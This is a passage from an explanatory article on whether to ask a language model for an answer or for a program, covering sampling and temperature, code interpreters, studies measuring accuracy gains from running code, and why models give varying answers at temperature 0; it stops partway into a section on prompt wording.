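# Asking a language model for an answer or for a program: reliability, review and what benchmarks measure

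## What is the difference between asking a model for an answer and asking it for a program?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. In chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude, the model continues a user's question with an answer. It can also write programs in languages such as Python. A user who needs something that can be calculated, such as a total, a date or a sorted list, can ask the model for the answer directly or for a program that a computer can run to get the answer.

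Some programmers routinely ask a model for a program instead of an answer. Girão Serrão (2026), in *Ask the LLM to write code for it*, describes a typical case. The transcript of a recording had come in two overlapping files, the timestamps in the second started again from zero, and the speaker labels did not match. When Girão Serrão asked ChatGPT to merge the files, it returned a botched partial transcript. Girão Serrão then asked for a script to merge them. ChatGPT worked out the overlap and the time offset, wrote and ran the script, and returned it with the merged transcript. This is one anecdote, and a second try at the plain request might have gone better, but it shows how small the change in the request can be.

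### How a model writes an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then repeats the computation with the longer text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives sampling as the unsurprising reason ChatGPT can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

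*Large Language Models*, a set of slides from a University of Washington computer science course, compares three of the rules for picking the next token, using the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, gives "the capital of France". Sampling from the whole distribution can give "accordion Tuesday gravel", because thousands of unlikely tokens together have a real chance of being picked. A common compromise samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up, for example, 90% of the probability.

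A setting called temperature controls how far the choice strays from the favourite. If s(w) is the score of token w and T is the temperature, then

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take two tokens with scores 2 and 1 and ignore the rest. At T = 1 the first has a probability of about 73%. At T = 0.5 it has 88%, and at T = 2 only 62%. As T falls towards zero the favourite takes everything, which is why people use "temperature 0" to mean greedy decoding.

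When a model writes "$1,200", it generates those characters the same way as the rest of the sentence, without a separate calculator. The sum is right if the model's internal computation put most of the probability on the right digits.

Models do better at many problems when they write out intermediate steps first, since every step becomes part of the input for the tokens after it. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) obtained such steps, now commonly called a chain of thought, by putting examples in the prompt. Each example includes reasoning between the question and the answer, which ordinary example prompts leave out, and the model continues the pattern for a new question. In one much-used example, Roger starts with 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the reasoning is that 2 cans of 3 is 6 and 5 + 6 = 11. Developers have since trained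 models to write steps like these without examples, often at great length.

Written reasoning of this kind is still the model's own text. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of problem-solving methods, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, that a chain of thought can be fluent and consistent but have no causal connection to the final answer.

### An example with three invoices

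Suppose that on 31 March 2026 a firm with three unpaid invoices wants the total of those more than 30 days overdue.

| Invoice | Amount | Issued | Due | Days overdue on 31 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,200 | 10 January | 9 February | 50 |
| B | $800 | 20 February | 22 March | 9 |
| C | $500 | 15 March | 14 April | not yet due |

An invoice becomes overdue after its due date, so the last column counts days from that date. Only A is more than 30 days overdue, so the right answer is $1,200.

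If the firm pastes in the amounts and dates (without the last column, which is the work to be done) and asks for the total, a model might reply:

> Invoice A was due on 9 February, 50 days ago. Invoice B was due on 22 March, 9 days ago. Invoice C is not due until 14 April. Only invoice A is more than 30 days overdue, so the total is $1,200.

If the firm asks for a program instead, the model might write this:

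```python
from datetime import date

invoices = [  # name, amount, issued, due
    ("A", 1200, date(2026, 1, 10), date(2026, 2, 9)),
    ("B",  800, date(2026, 2, 20), date(2026, 3, 22)),
    ("C",  500, date(2026, 3, 15), date(2026, 4, 14)),
]

def overdue_total(invoices, today, days=30):
    return sum(amount for name, amount, issued, due in invoices
               if (today - due).days > days)

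print(overdue_total(invoices, date(2026, 3, 31)))
```

Python prints 1200, the same answer as in the paragraph. If the firm only needs to process these three invoices once, it has little reason to prefer either reply. But the program, unlike the paragraph, contains a rule that also applies to invoices nobody has entered yet.

### What happens when a model runs code

A program does nothing until something runs it. The firm could copy the code to its own computer. Increasingly, though, the chat product or the developer's software runs it on the spot, with a tool usually called a code interpreter. The sequence goes like this:

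1. The software sends the model the question, along with a description of the tool.
2. The model generates tokens as usual. At some point these may form a tool call, a specially marked stretch of text that contains a program or a command.
3. The software recognises the marking, stops sampling, and passes the code to an interpreter inside a container, a closed-off computing environment.
4. The interpreter runs the code. The software adds whatever it printed, or the error message, to the end of the text.
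5. Sampling resumes with that output as part of the input. The model may produce another tool call, or a reply to the user.

*From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's system the model "only proposes a tool call" and cannot carry it out. The output it gets back may be incomplete, because the model sets a cap on the output of each command and the platform cuts the middle out of anything longer. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* guide, a model whose code fails can keep rewriting and rerunning it until it works. This catches crashes, but not code that runs without errors and adds up the wrong invoices.

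A model that can run code doesn't always do so. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documentation lists the cases in which Claude runs code, including data analysis and mathematics with large numbers or many steps. Claude answers directly when asked for simple arithmetic or well-known facts. The firm's invoice question falls between these cases, so the same product might run code or answer directly. Anthropic advises users who want code for a borderline request to ask for it explicitly.

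### Three arrangements, and the two parts in which they differ

*Why Synthesis Coding Still Writes Code in the Age of LLMs* (2025), an essay by a software practitioner, points out that an answer in a chat may already be the output of a program that the user never looked at. Whether someone uses a chat or a programming tool therefore doesn't determine whether the model gives an answer or writes a program, so it helps to distinguish three arrangements instead.

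A model answers unaided when the answer comes from its own generated text, including any written reasoning, without outside tools. It answers with code execution when it writes a program during the task, an interpreter runs the program, and the model uses the output. A kept program is one that a model writes once and someone saves, so that it can run on new inputs without further requests to the model.

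*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides two terms that make the differences precise. The trace is the intermediate work between the question and the answer, either prose reasoning or code. The executor is whatever turns the trace into an answer, either the model itself or an interpreter. Because the two can vary separately, Tong and colleagues also had models work through their own code in text, without Python.

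| Arrangement | Trace | Executor | When the question comes up again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering unaided | Prose reasoning, if any | The model | The model writes a new answer |
| Answering with code execution | A program for this occasion | An interpreter | The model writes a new program |
| Kept program | A saved program | An interpreter | The same program runs on the new data |

Let x be the question and its data, z the trace and y the answer. A model answering unaided samples z given x, then samples y given x and z, so chance can affect both steps. With an interpreter, the second step becomes y = Exec(x, z), which gives one output for a given program and data, unless the program uses random numbers or live data. The first step still involves chance, because the model samples a new program each time. Reusing a saved program removes this chance too, because z was sampled only once and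 every later answer is Exec applied to new data and the same z.

In practice, the middle arrangement is a little less tidy than the symbols suggest, because the model usually reads the interpreter's output and writes the reply, and it can still get a figure wrong when it does. Sometimes the question requires this extra step. For example, a program might calculate that two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m. If the question asks for a time of day, the model has to convert 2.05 hours to 2 hours and 3 minutes and reply 1:03 p.m.

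A program that a model writes is not kept automatically, so somebody has to save it where the next person can find it. OpenAI's containers expire after 20 minutes without use, and everything in them is lost. Anthropic starts a new container for each request unless the developer asks for an earlier one, and a container lasts at most 30 days.

Both companies now offer a way to do that through "skills", which are folders of instructions and files for a model to draw on. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, from Anthropic, gives the example of a ready-made Python script that extracts the form fields from a PDF. Claude can run the script without reading either the script or the PDF into its input. The script is saved and reused, but the model still decides when to call it and what to do with the result, and those decisions are sampled afresh in each conversation.

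### Where the idea came from

The use of programs as a form of reasoning predates chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues wrote that generating and executing a program can count as a type of reasoning, and they described their method as a generalisation that uses prose for tasks no program covers. Later the same year, two groups returned to programs for questions that involve calculation.

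*PAL*, short for program-aided language models (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, November 2022), started from the observation that models often broke a problem into the right steps and then got the arithmetic wrong. Its prompts therefore contained example questions and programs but no final answers. In an example about tennis balls, "2 cans of 3 tennis balls each" came with the line `bought_balls = 2 * 3`, and the last line added these to the original 5 balls without stating the total of 11. The model wrote a similar program for a new question, and a Python interpreter ran it to compute the answer.

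Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, made the same split and gave more specific reasons for it. They argued that language models make mistakes with large numbers, cannot solve complicated equations, and are very inefficient at repeating a step many times. To illustrate the last point, they calculated that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has about a half of one percent chance of getting 50 in a row right (0.9 to the power 50). The 90% is an assumption for illustration, and the calculation treats the errors as independent. A Python loop, by contrast, takes a few lines however many times it runs.

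The two methods treated written reasoning differently. Gao and colleagues let the model write its reasoning as comments, which Python ignores. Chen and colleagues found that, without examples to follow, the model could reason in comments instead of writing a program, so in that setting they lowered the probability of the "#" sign that begins a comment. Both groups insisted on meaningful variable names, such as `num_apples_in_basket`, to keep the code tied to the question.

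Later work applied the idea beyond word problems. *SciML Agents* (2025), subtitled "Write the Solver, Not the Solution", applies it to differential equations. The model chooses a suitable numerical method and writes the code, so the answer relies on numerical algorithms developed over decades.

### The case for the program, and a question about tests

People who recommend asking for a program tend to conflate several claims that need to be assessed separately, because evidence for one may not support another.

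Gao and colleagues argue that an interpreter can carry out any complex computation accurately once the program is correct, so the program is the only thing left to get right. The same argument applies when a model answers by running code, whether or not anyone saves the code.

A procedure is reproducible if someone else can run it on the same input and get the same output. A colleague who runs the invoice program on the same list with the same date should get $1,200, even a year later, while a colleague who asks the model again gets a new sample, which may differ. Anthropic says of its PDF script that "because code is deterministic, this workflow is consistent and repeatable." This holds fully only if the program is kept, because a model that writes new code each time may write different code.

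The two also differ in auditability, which is a reviewer's ability to establish how an output was produced and to check each step. In the invoice program, a single condition determines which invoices count. A reviewer can read it, test it on an invoice exactly 30 days overdue, and know that it alone produced the total. A reviewer can't rely on a paragraph of reasoning in the same way if, as Cai and colleagues warn, it can be disconnected from the answer it accompanies.

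The last claim is that a program costs less to use repeatedly. A firm that keeps the program pays for the model once, and each later run takes a moment of ordinary computing. Anthropic notes that sorting a list by generating tokens is "far more expensive than simply running a sorting algorithm". It charges five cents an hour per container to run code, after a free monthly allowance.

Whether the model or Python produced a correct total matters a good deal to anyone testing the model, though it hardly matters to a firm chasing invoices. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A score earned with a code interpreter measures the model and the interpreter together, rather than the model alone. On a benchmark of a thousand invoice lists, a model with Python could get full marks by writing the function above once, without adding up a single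 list itself. Without Python, the same model might understand the question equally well and still make an arithmetic mistake in one of the lists. This leaves open which score should count as the measure of how well the model reasons.

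## Does running code make answers more accurate, and when does it not?

A model can get the invoice question wrong by using the wrong rule, such as counting days from the issue date instead of the due date, or by using the right rule and making an arithmetic mistake. Running code helps with arithmetic mistakes. It does much less about a wrong rule, because a model that misunderstands "overdue" will probably write the same misunderstanding into its program, and Python will then produce the wrong total even though the arithmetic is correct.

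### Method and execution

Without running code, a model has to pick a correct method and carry out every step correctly to get the right answer, except in the rare cases where two mistakes cancel out. With code, it still has to pick a correct method, and then turn that method into a program that runs.

Suppose a model picks a right method with probability m, gets each of n steps right with probability q, and turns a right method into a working program with probability c. If errors in different steps are independent, the accuracies are

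unaided: m × qⁿ

with code: m × c

Take m = 0.9, q = 0.99 and c = 0.95, and count one step per invoice.

| Invoices | Unaided | With code |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.3% | 85.5% |
| 40 | 60.2% | 85.5% |
| 400 | 1.6% | 85.5% |

Code helps more as the calculation gets longer. With three invoices, the model is slightly more accurate without it. The two methods are equally accurate at about five, where 0.99ⁿ falls to 0.95, and with 400 invoices the model without code is nearly always wrong.

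The numbers are invented, and real errors aren't independent, since a model can notice a slip and go back. Still, m is a factor in both formulas, so it limits the accuracy of either approach but doesn't affect which is more accurate. This no longer holds when having an interpreter changes which method the model picks, as it sometimes does.

### One program, two executors

A prose answer and a program's output differ in how the reasoning is written (prose or code) and in what carries it out (the model or Python), so a difference in accuracy could come from either. To separate the two, Tong and colleagues had each model answer every question in prose, with an instruction never to use code. Each model also wrote a Python function for every question and worked through it in text, and Python then ran the same function.

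The 40 tasks covered arithmetic, sorting, string matching, geometry, searches through networks, and optimisation problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Six models answered 1,113 problems three times each, giving 20,034 comparisons. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for all tasks and for the three largest groups.

| Tasks | Prose | Code, worked through by the model | Code, run by Python |
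|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 17.21 | 17.37 | 48.84 |
| Basic arithmetic (3 tasks) | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| Work grows with the square of the input (16 tasks) | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| NP-hard, with no known fast method for large cases (6 tasks) | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |

Writing code instead of prose made no measurable difference to accuracy when the model executed the code itself. The gap was 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61. Running the same code in Python added 31.47 points (29.20 to 33.71). Because the program was identical in both code conditions, the improvement came from having Python execute it, not from better planning or from writing code.

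The 31.47-point gap is the difference between two kinds of cases. In 33.08% of cases, running the program in Python gave the right answer, but the model got it wrong when working through the same program. In 1.61%, the model was right and Python was wrong. So when a program gave the right answer in Python, the models failed to reach it about two times in three (33.08 out of 48.84). Even the 1.61% may overstate how often models made up for a bad program, because a model can ignore its own code and answer straight from the question.

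Results in *ReMind* (2025), a separate test of how well models trace code, fit this suspicion. One model correctly predicted the output of 85.5% of its own programs but only about 48–55% of other models' programs. If it had only been tracing the code line by line, who wrote it should have mattered less. Perhaps its predictions relied partly on what the program was meant to compute, though code in its own style may also be easier for it to trace.

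Python still gave the wrong answer in about half of Tong and colleagues' cases. Of the failures they classified, 70% were programs that ran but returned a wrong answer, and the rest were syntax errors, crashes and timeouts. Many of the wrong answers were probably specification errors, where a program runs correctly but computes something other than what was asked. An interpreter does not correct such errors of method.

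There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. All six models (two from Google's Gemini Flash line, two from Mistral, plus GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) were small or old by the time the results came out in 2026. The interpreter also came with libraries such as PuLP, which solves optimisation problems, so some of Python's benefit on the NP-hard tasks may have come from algorithms the models didn't write.

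On ten of the 40 tasks, including some sorting and scheduling tasks, all three conditions scored zero. At least one of the six models could probably write a working sort, so I suspect the prompts led to answers that didn't match the format the grader expected. That would lower all three overall percentages without creating the gap between them.

Tong and colleagues also tried to show directly that code is no worse than prose as a trace. They model a trace as a core that determines the answer plus incidental wording, and assume that prose has the same core as code but more variation in wording. Under these assumptions, the expected squared error of any linear predictor is no larger with code than with prose. But this follows almost immediately from the assumption that the extra words carry no information about the answer.

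Their experiment on the same point is more informative. They translated programs back into prose and gave models the question with either the translation or the original prose reasoning. The main test found no significant difference, but in a follow-up with Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy was lower with the translation at every setting. With five example translations in the prompt, it was 50.0% with the translation, 55.7% with the original reasoning and 32.7% with the question alone. So programs may leave out a little of what prose includes, but this loss is small compared with the gain from running them.

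### Do the newest models still need an interpreter?

A more capable model has a higher q, so it should lose less by executing its own steps. Tong and colleagues tested two stronger models on a subset of 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in prose, 41.4% when it worked through its code itself and 54.0% when Python ran the code. This is the same pattern with a much smaller gap. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, respectively.

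These percentages have different denominators, though. Only 324 of GPT-5.4's Python runs counted, and 138 of Opus 4.6's. If the missing runs count as wrong, GPT-5.4 still scores about seven points higher with Python than in prose, while Opus 4.6 drops to 31% with Python, against 50% in prose. The Opus figures are therefore weak evidence for or against using Python.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) ran a cleaner test on newer models in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. (OOD means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) They built a puzzle that can be solved by a simple method, but one that takes an enormous number of steps to carry out.

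A hidden formula turns a row of zeros and ones into a single bit. The formula has many terms, each with its own switch in the row, and each term uses three of twelve other bits. A term contributes a 1 if its switch is on and all three of its bits are 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms contribute. The model receives the first g terms and 32 new rows with their outputs. In all of these rows, the next term's switch is on and every later switch is off. The model must work out which three bits the next term uses.

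The method goes like this:

1. For each row, count how many of the known terms contribute a 1.
2. If the count is odd, flip the row's output. What remains is the value of the next term.
3. Take the rows where that value is 1. The three bits must be 1 in all of them, and usually only three bits are.

A few lines of Python can do this for any g. Doing it by hand with 127 known terms takes roughly 2,000 checks, because there are 32 rows and about half the switches are on in a typical row. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

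Koplow and colleagues gave the puzzle to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both set to high reasoning effort. The table shows correct answers out of completed attempts.

| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Sol, with code | Opus, no tools | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| 127 | 3/100 | 50/50 | 3/100 | 49/50 |
| 255 | 1/100 | 44/46 | 0/100 | 49/50 |

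Four more of Sol's attempts with code ended in server errors, and counting them as failures lowers its last score to 88%. The results don't show where between 15 and 127 terms accuracy without code drops, but they show that 2026 frontier models can program a method almost perfectly and still be unable to carry it out without code on long problems.

The benefit of code might come from prompting a model to think more carefully, or from giving it chances to revise, rather than from running the program. Koplow and colleagues tested this on two small models, the 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Thinking, using cases in which a model had just solved the step with 31 known terms by running code. They kept the whole conversation, including the successful program and its output, then told the model that it could no longer run code and gave it the data for the next step.

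Each model now had a working program and only needed to apply it to new rows. The smaller model got 0.2% right and the larger one 0.4%, about the same as guessing, and three rounds of revision didn't help. In the formula's terms, the models had both the method and the program, but qⁿ was close to zero.

This puzzle is an extreme case because its designers removed every shortcut. Most questions people ask need far fewer than 2,000 exact steps.

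### How much code helps across easier and harder tasks

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, tested a wider range of difficulty. Their benchmark generates new problems for 44 tasks, so that models can't have memorised the answers. The easy tasks include adding and sorting lists, the medium ones continue number sequences, and the hard ones include Sudoku and logic puzzles. GPT-5 had the following percentages correct:

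| Level | No tools | Code only | Calculator, code and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.4 | 95.8 | 97.3 |
| Medium | 61.6 | 76.4 | 81.7 |
| Hard | 50.3 | 67.2 | 71.7 |

Code alone added 13 points on average, with gains of 7 points on easy tasks, 15 on medium ones and 17 on hard ones. The benchmark's summary gives a drop of 16.81 points for GPT-5 without tools, but that figure compares having no tools with having all three.

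The gain from using code varies much more between individual tasks than between levels. With code, accuracy rose from 94.2% to 98.2% on finding the largest number in a list, and from 12.3% to 67.2% on 9×9 Sudoku. It also rose a lot on Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs.

The reported scores for hard tasks without tools are inconsistent. The overall score is 50.3%, but the ten individual task scores average about 38%, and only one is above 50.3%. The true gain on hard tasks could therefore be considerably larger than 17 points.

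The results for GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the family, are also odd. It scored 71.8% on easy tasks with code and 96.1% with all three tools, although the calculator and web search each added little on their own. Srivastava and colleagues report elsewhere that longer reasoning alone raises this model's score on easy tasks from 52% to 96%, so the runs with all tools may also have had more room to reason. Code helped GPT-5 on every task in the per-task results, so I am confident that it improves accuracy, but I wouldn't rely on the exact size of the improvement.

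Even with Python, GPT-5 failed a third of the Sudokus. A short program that tries digits and backtracks when it hits a contradiction can solve any ordinary Sudoku, so the failures must come from the code the model wrote or from how it used the result. In a separate breakdown of tool use, GPT-5 wrote correct code 91.3% of the time and interpreted the output correctly 88.7% of the time, compared with 37.4% and 32.1% for Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model. This reliability is c in the formula, and for a weak model it can be low enough to cancel most of the benefit.

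### What an interpreter adds besides calculation

Running a program can also reveal errors that the model can then fix, which can raise c. In Koplow and colleagues' puzzle, the 30-billion-parameter model often needed to run code only once, even with 127 known terms, while the 4-billion-parameter model had to run and fix its code several times.

*AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can write mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean, which checks each proof and reports where it fails. This kind of feedback matters more on the benchmark than calculation does. Two models were tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. With all their tools, one solved 36 to 38 of the 72 problems over three runs, and the other solved 43 or 44. When they could only read and edit files, each solved one. They had then lost a search engine for existing theorems as well as the proof checker, so the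 lack of feedback doesn't account for the whole drop.

Running code helps only if the model can act on the feedback. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes a test of coding agents in deliberately awkward languages such as Brainfuck, whose programs consist of eight symbols. Agents could run the interpreter 3, 5, 15, 30 or unlimited times per problem. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more problems when it had more runs, but agents that solved almost nothing with three runs still solved almost nothing with many, because they had no method for solving the problems and didn't find one by running code more often.

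### When having the tool leads to a worse method

So far, the method has been the same with and without code. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) looked for cases where the method changes. They worried that a model with Python would try examples when it should be working out why something is true.

A program can test many cases of a false claim without finding a counterexample. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so if a program tested only those values, its results would suggest that the expression always gives primes. But n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

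The researchers collected competition mathematics problems and used a language model to pick out 1,679 for which Python would help but not be enough. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these, with and without a code interpreter. Average final-answer accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the interpreter, and six of the seven models improved. OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most, from 45.1% to 64.4%, while GPT-4.1-mini fell from 30.0% to 28.7%.

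The reasoning, however, seemed somewhat worse with tools. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues looked only at problems with correct final answers and asked GPT-5 to judge which of a model's two solutions contained fewer errors. It preferred the solution written without tools 52.4% of the time on average across models, and 58.6% for GPT-4.1-mini's solutions. Solutions written with tools also left out slightly more of the steps in the reference solutions (48.8% against 46.2%).

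The interpreter also changed the types of error the models made. Arithmetic mistakes became rarer, while faulty logic, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies became more common in nearly all the models. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this effect "tool-induced myopia".

The average effect is small and doesn't hold for every model. The tool-assisted solutions of o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models with the largest gains in accuracy, were also preferred, at rates of 50.9% and 58.6%. The judge was one of the seven models tested. Counting missing steps also penalises valid solutions that take a different route from the reference.

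One study found that reasoning got worse as models made more tool calls, but harder tasks probably lead to more calls, so this doesn't show that the calls caused the decline. A manual check of the ten most suspicious solutions from each model found the problem in 54.3% of them. Because these solutions were picked for being suspicious, that percentage doesn't show how common the problem is overall.

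A user who needs a number is usually better off having the model run code, but one who needs a proof may get a correct conclusion with a gap in the argument.

Telling a model to rely less on its code can make its answers less accurate. When GPT-4.1 was given an added sentence telling it to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints", the judge preferred the new solutions to the ordinary tool-assisted ones 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it had scored with no tool. Training the model on pairs of better and worse solutions raised accuracy slightly, from 27.0% to 27.6%, and the judge preferred its solutions 58.2% of the time.

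### What the extra accuracy costs

Ghoshal and Al-Bustami (2026) measured both time and accuracy in *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?* They compared a model giving a single direct answer with a system that planned, used tools, and revised its plan until it was ready to answer. The tools were web search and database queries rather than Python, but a database query is also a small program that a model writes and another system runs.

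On questions about historical events, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 47.5% to 67.5% with the database tools, while the average time per question rose from about 8 seconds to 317. The smaller GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 35% to 55% with Wikipedia search, and its average time rose from 7 seconds to 84.

The second task was to write replies to people on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, who invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Tools appeared to hurt performance on this task. GPT-4o's score fell from 70% to 40% and GPT-4o-mini's from 75% to 50%, and both models took longer.

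I would put little weight on the second result. A reply counted as correct if it shared enough words with one written by a person, which measures resemblance rather than persuasiveness. At least one prompt in the tool-using system asked for a succinct reply that named its sources, and following that instruction would probably reduce the overlap.

The samples were also small. The final accuracies come from 40 items per task, so the 20-point gain on event questions amounts to eight questions. Half of the 40 items had also been used for tuning.

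The 40-fold delay doesn't apply to running a short program either, because it included repeated planning and many calls to outside services. In Koplow and colleagues' measurements on their puzzle with 31 known terms, running the code took less than a second. Total token use rose by at most about 35%, and for the larger Qwen models it often fell, because a short program replaced a long calculation in text.

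### Which tasks gain

The formula suggests comparing the chance that the model gets every step right itself (qⁿ) with the chance that it writes a program that captures the task (c). Code should help most when a short, exact rule covers the task and the input requires applying that rule many times, as in Sudoku, long sums and the switch puzzle. Finding the largest number in a list has an equally short rule, but GPT-5 rarely gets it wrong, so code can improve accuracy only slightly.

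Some tasks, at the other extreme, have a rule that nobody can write down. Suppose the firm with the unpaid invoices wants to know which customers are annoyed. A program could search their emails for "disappointed" or "unacceptable", but it would miss "this is now the third time I have written". People recognise that tone without using a rule that could be written in a few lines of Python. A model usually can too, but a program could do so reliably only by passing the email to a model. For a task like this, c is close to zero, however good the model is at programming. There is much less experimental evidence for such tasks than for calculation, partly because answers are harder to score when there's no agreed rule for what counts as correct.

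Some perception tasks can be done by calculation rather than judgment. A digital image is a grid of numbers, so a program can crop it, measure distances and compare colours. In *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026), six models answered 7–13% of a set of image problems correctly in ordinary prose, and at most 25% with extended reasoning. A model with 27 billion parameters went from 8.6% to 32.6% when it was given a plain Python interpreter with no image-recognition functions. Letting it build up a collection of procedures that had worked before raised its score to 55.9%.

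Where plain Python isn't enough, a program can call a separate model that recognises objects. *S-Agent 2.0* (2026) does this for questions about rooms, such as how large an object is or how far apart two things are, and reports a large gain from the tools with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The recognition still doesn't follow rules that anyone wrote down, but it produces positions and sizes that ordinary code can use. Whether a task involves seeing therefore matters less than whether the input can be turned into numbers or labels without losing the information the question depends on.

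Many tasks need both interpretation and exact calculation. In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025), the model plans and interprets in ordinary language and leaves exact calculations, loops and searches to code. Working this way, and given a few examples, models without special training in reasoning matched or beat reasoning-trained models on a range of tasks. The firm could take a similar approach to find the total overdue from customers who aren't disputing their bills. The model would read each email and mark the invoice as disputed or not, and a program would work out which undisputed invoices are overdue and add them up.

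## Why does a model give different answers to the same question, and what does a program fix?

Accuracy scores are averages over many attempts. A firm that wants its overdue total every month also needs to know whether the model will be right each time. The model's answer can change from one request to the next because of how the software picks tokens, what else the server is processing, how the question is worded, or changes the provider has made to the model.

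### Sampling

Sampling is the only source of variation that developers add on purpose. At any temperature above zero, the replies to two identical requests can diverge at any token, and every later token then depends on the one that differed.

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured how much models' outputs vary in financial work. Five models answered questions about the annual reports of three American banks, wrote client messages in a fixed format, and turned requests into SQL, a database query language. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in total. The table shows the percentage of identical outputs for two of the tasks.

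| Model | Bank reports, T = 0 | Bank reports, T = 0.2 | SQL, T = 0 | SQL, T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 56.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Granite-3-8B | 100 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 56.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 31.3 |

The two smallest models show the effect of sampling most clearly, because their answers never varied at temperature 0 but did at 0.2. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 16 runs, which gives a score of 56.3% a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 77%. Four of the five models wrote the same SQL every time, perhaps because a short query in a strict language leaves fewer plausible choices for the next token than a prose answer does.

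These percentages overstate how often the substance changed, because a single different character counts as a different output. Two replies about the invoices could be worded differently and both give $1,200. The percentages also don't measure accuracy, since a model that repeats the same wrong total 16 times scores 100%.

### Arithmetic that changes with the server's load

Three of the five models varied even at temperature 0, where sampling plays no part. The cause lies in how computers add.

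A computer stores most non-whole numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when it is added to such a large number. The same sum gives 0.1 when it is rearranged as 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20).

Producing a single token takes an enormous number of additions. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes to keep the whole chip busy. The number of other people using the service can therefore change the last digits of a token's score.

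Thinking Machines identified this as the main reason that nearly all model services vary at temperature 0. When it repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results were identical to the last digit. This counts against the common explanation that answers vary because a chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order. A server given exactly the same set of requests would also return the same answers each time, but a user controls only one of those requests, and the others can change the answer.

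The difference usually has no effect because the most likely token is well ahead of the others, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first. Thinking Machines gave the 235-billion-parameter model Qwen3 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed. After Thinking Machines switched to software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

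LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for another serving program, SGLang. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs per test, while the deterministic mode produced one in every test.

These results count against a conclusion of Khatchadourian and Franco, who attribute GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency to its size and architecture and recommend models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. Thinking Machines made a model almost twice as large as GPT-OSS-120B fully repeatable without changing the model. GPT-OSS-120B was also the only model of its size in the comparison, and it writes out reasoning before it answers, so two runs have more text in which to diverge.

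Making a model's answers repeatable slows it down. In Thinking Machines' test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. A firm that runs its own model can decide whether repeatability is worth the delay, but a customer of a chat service usually can't.

Even a perfectly repeatable model wouldn't solve the firm's problem, because it would only be guaranteed to give the same answer when the input is identical. April's invoice list differs from March's, so the model has to do a new calculation and can make a mistake it didn't make in March.

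### Wording

Two people in the firm might word the same request differently, one asking for invoices "more than 30 days overdue" and the other for invoices "over a month late". In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked six open models the same questions in five wordings, always at temperature 0.

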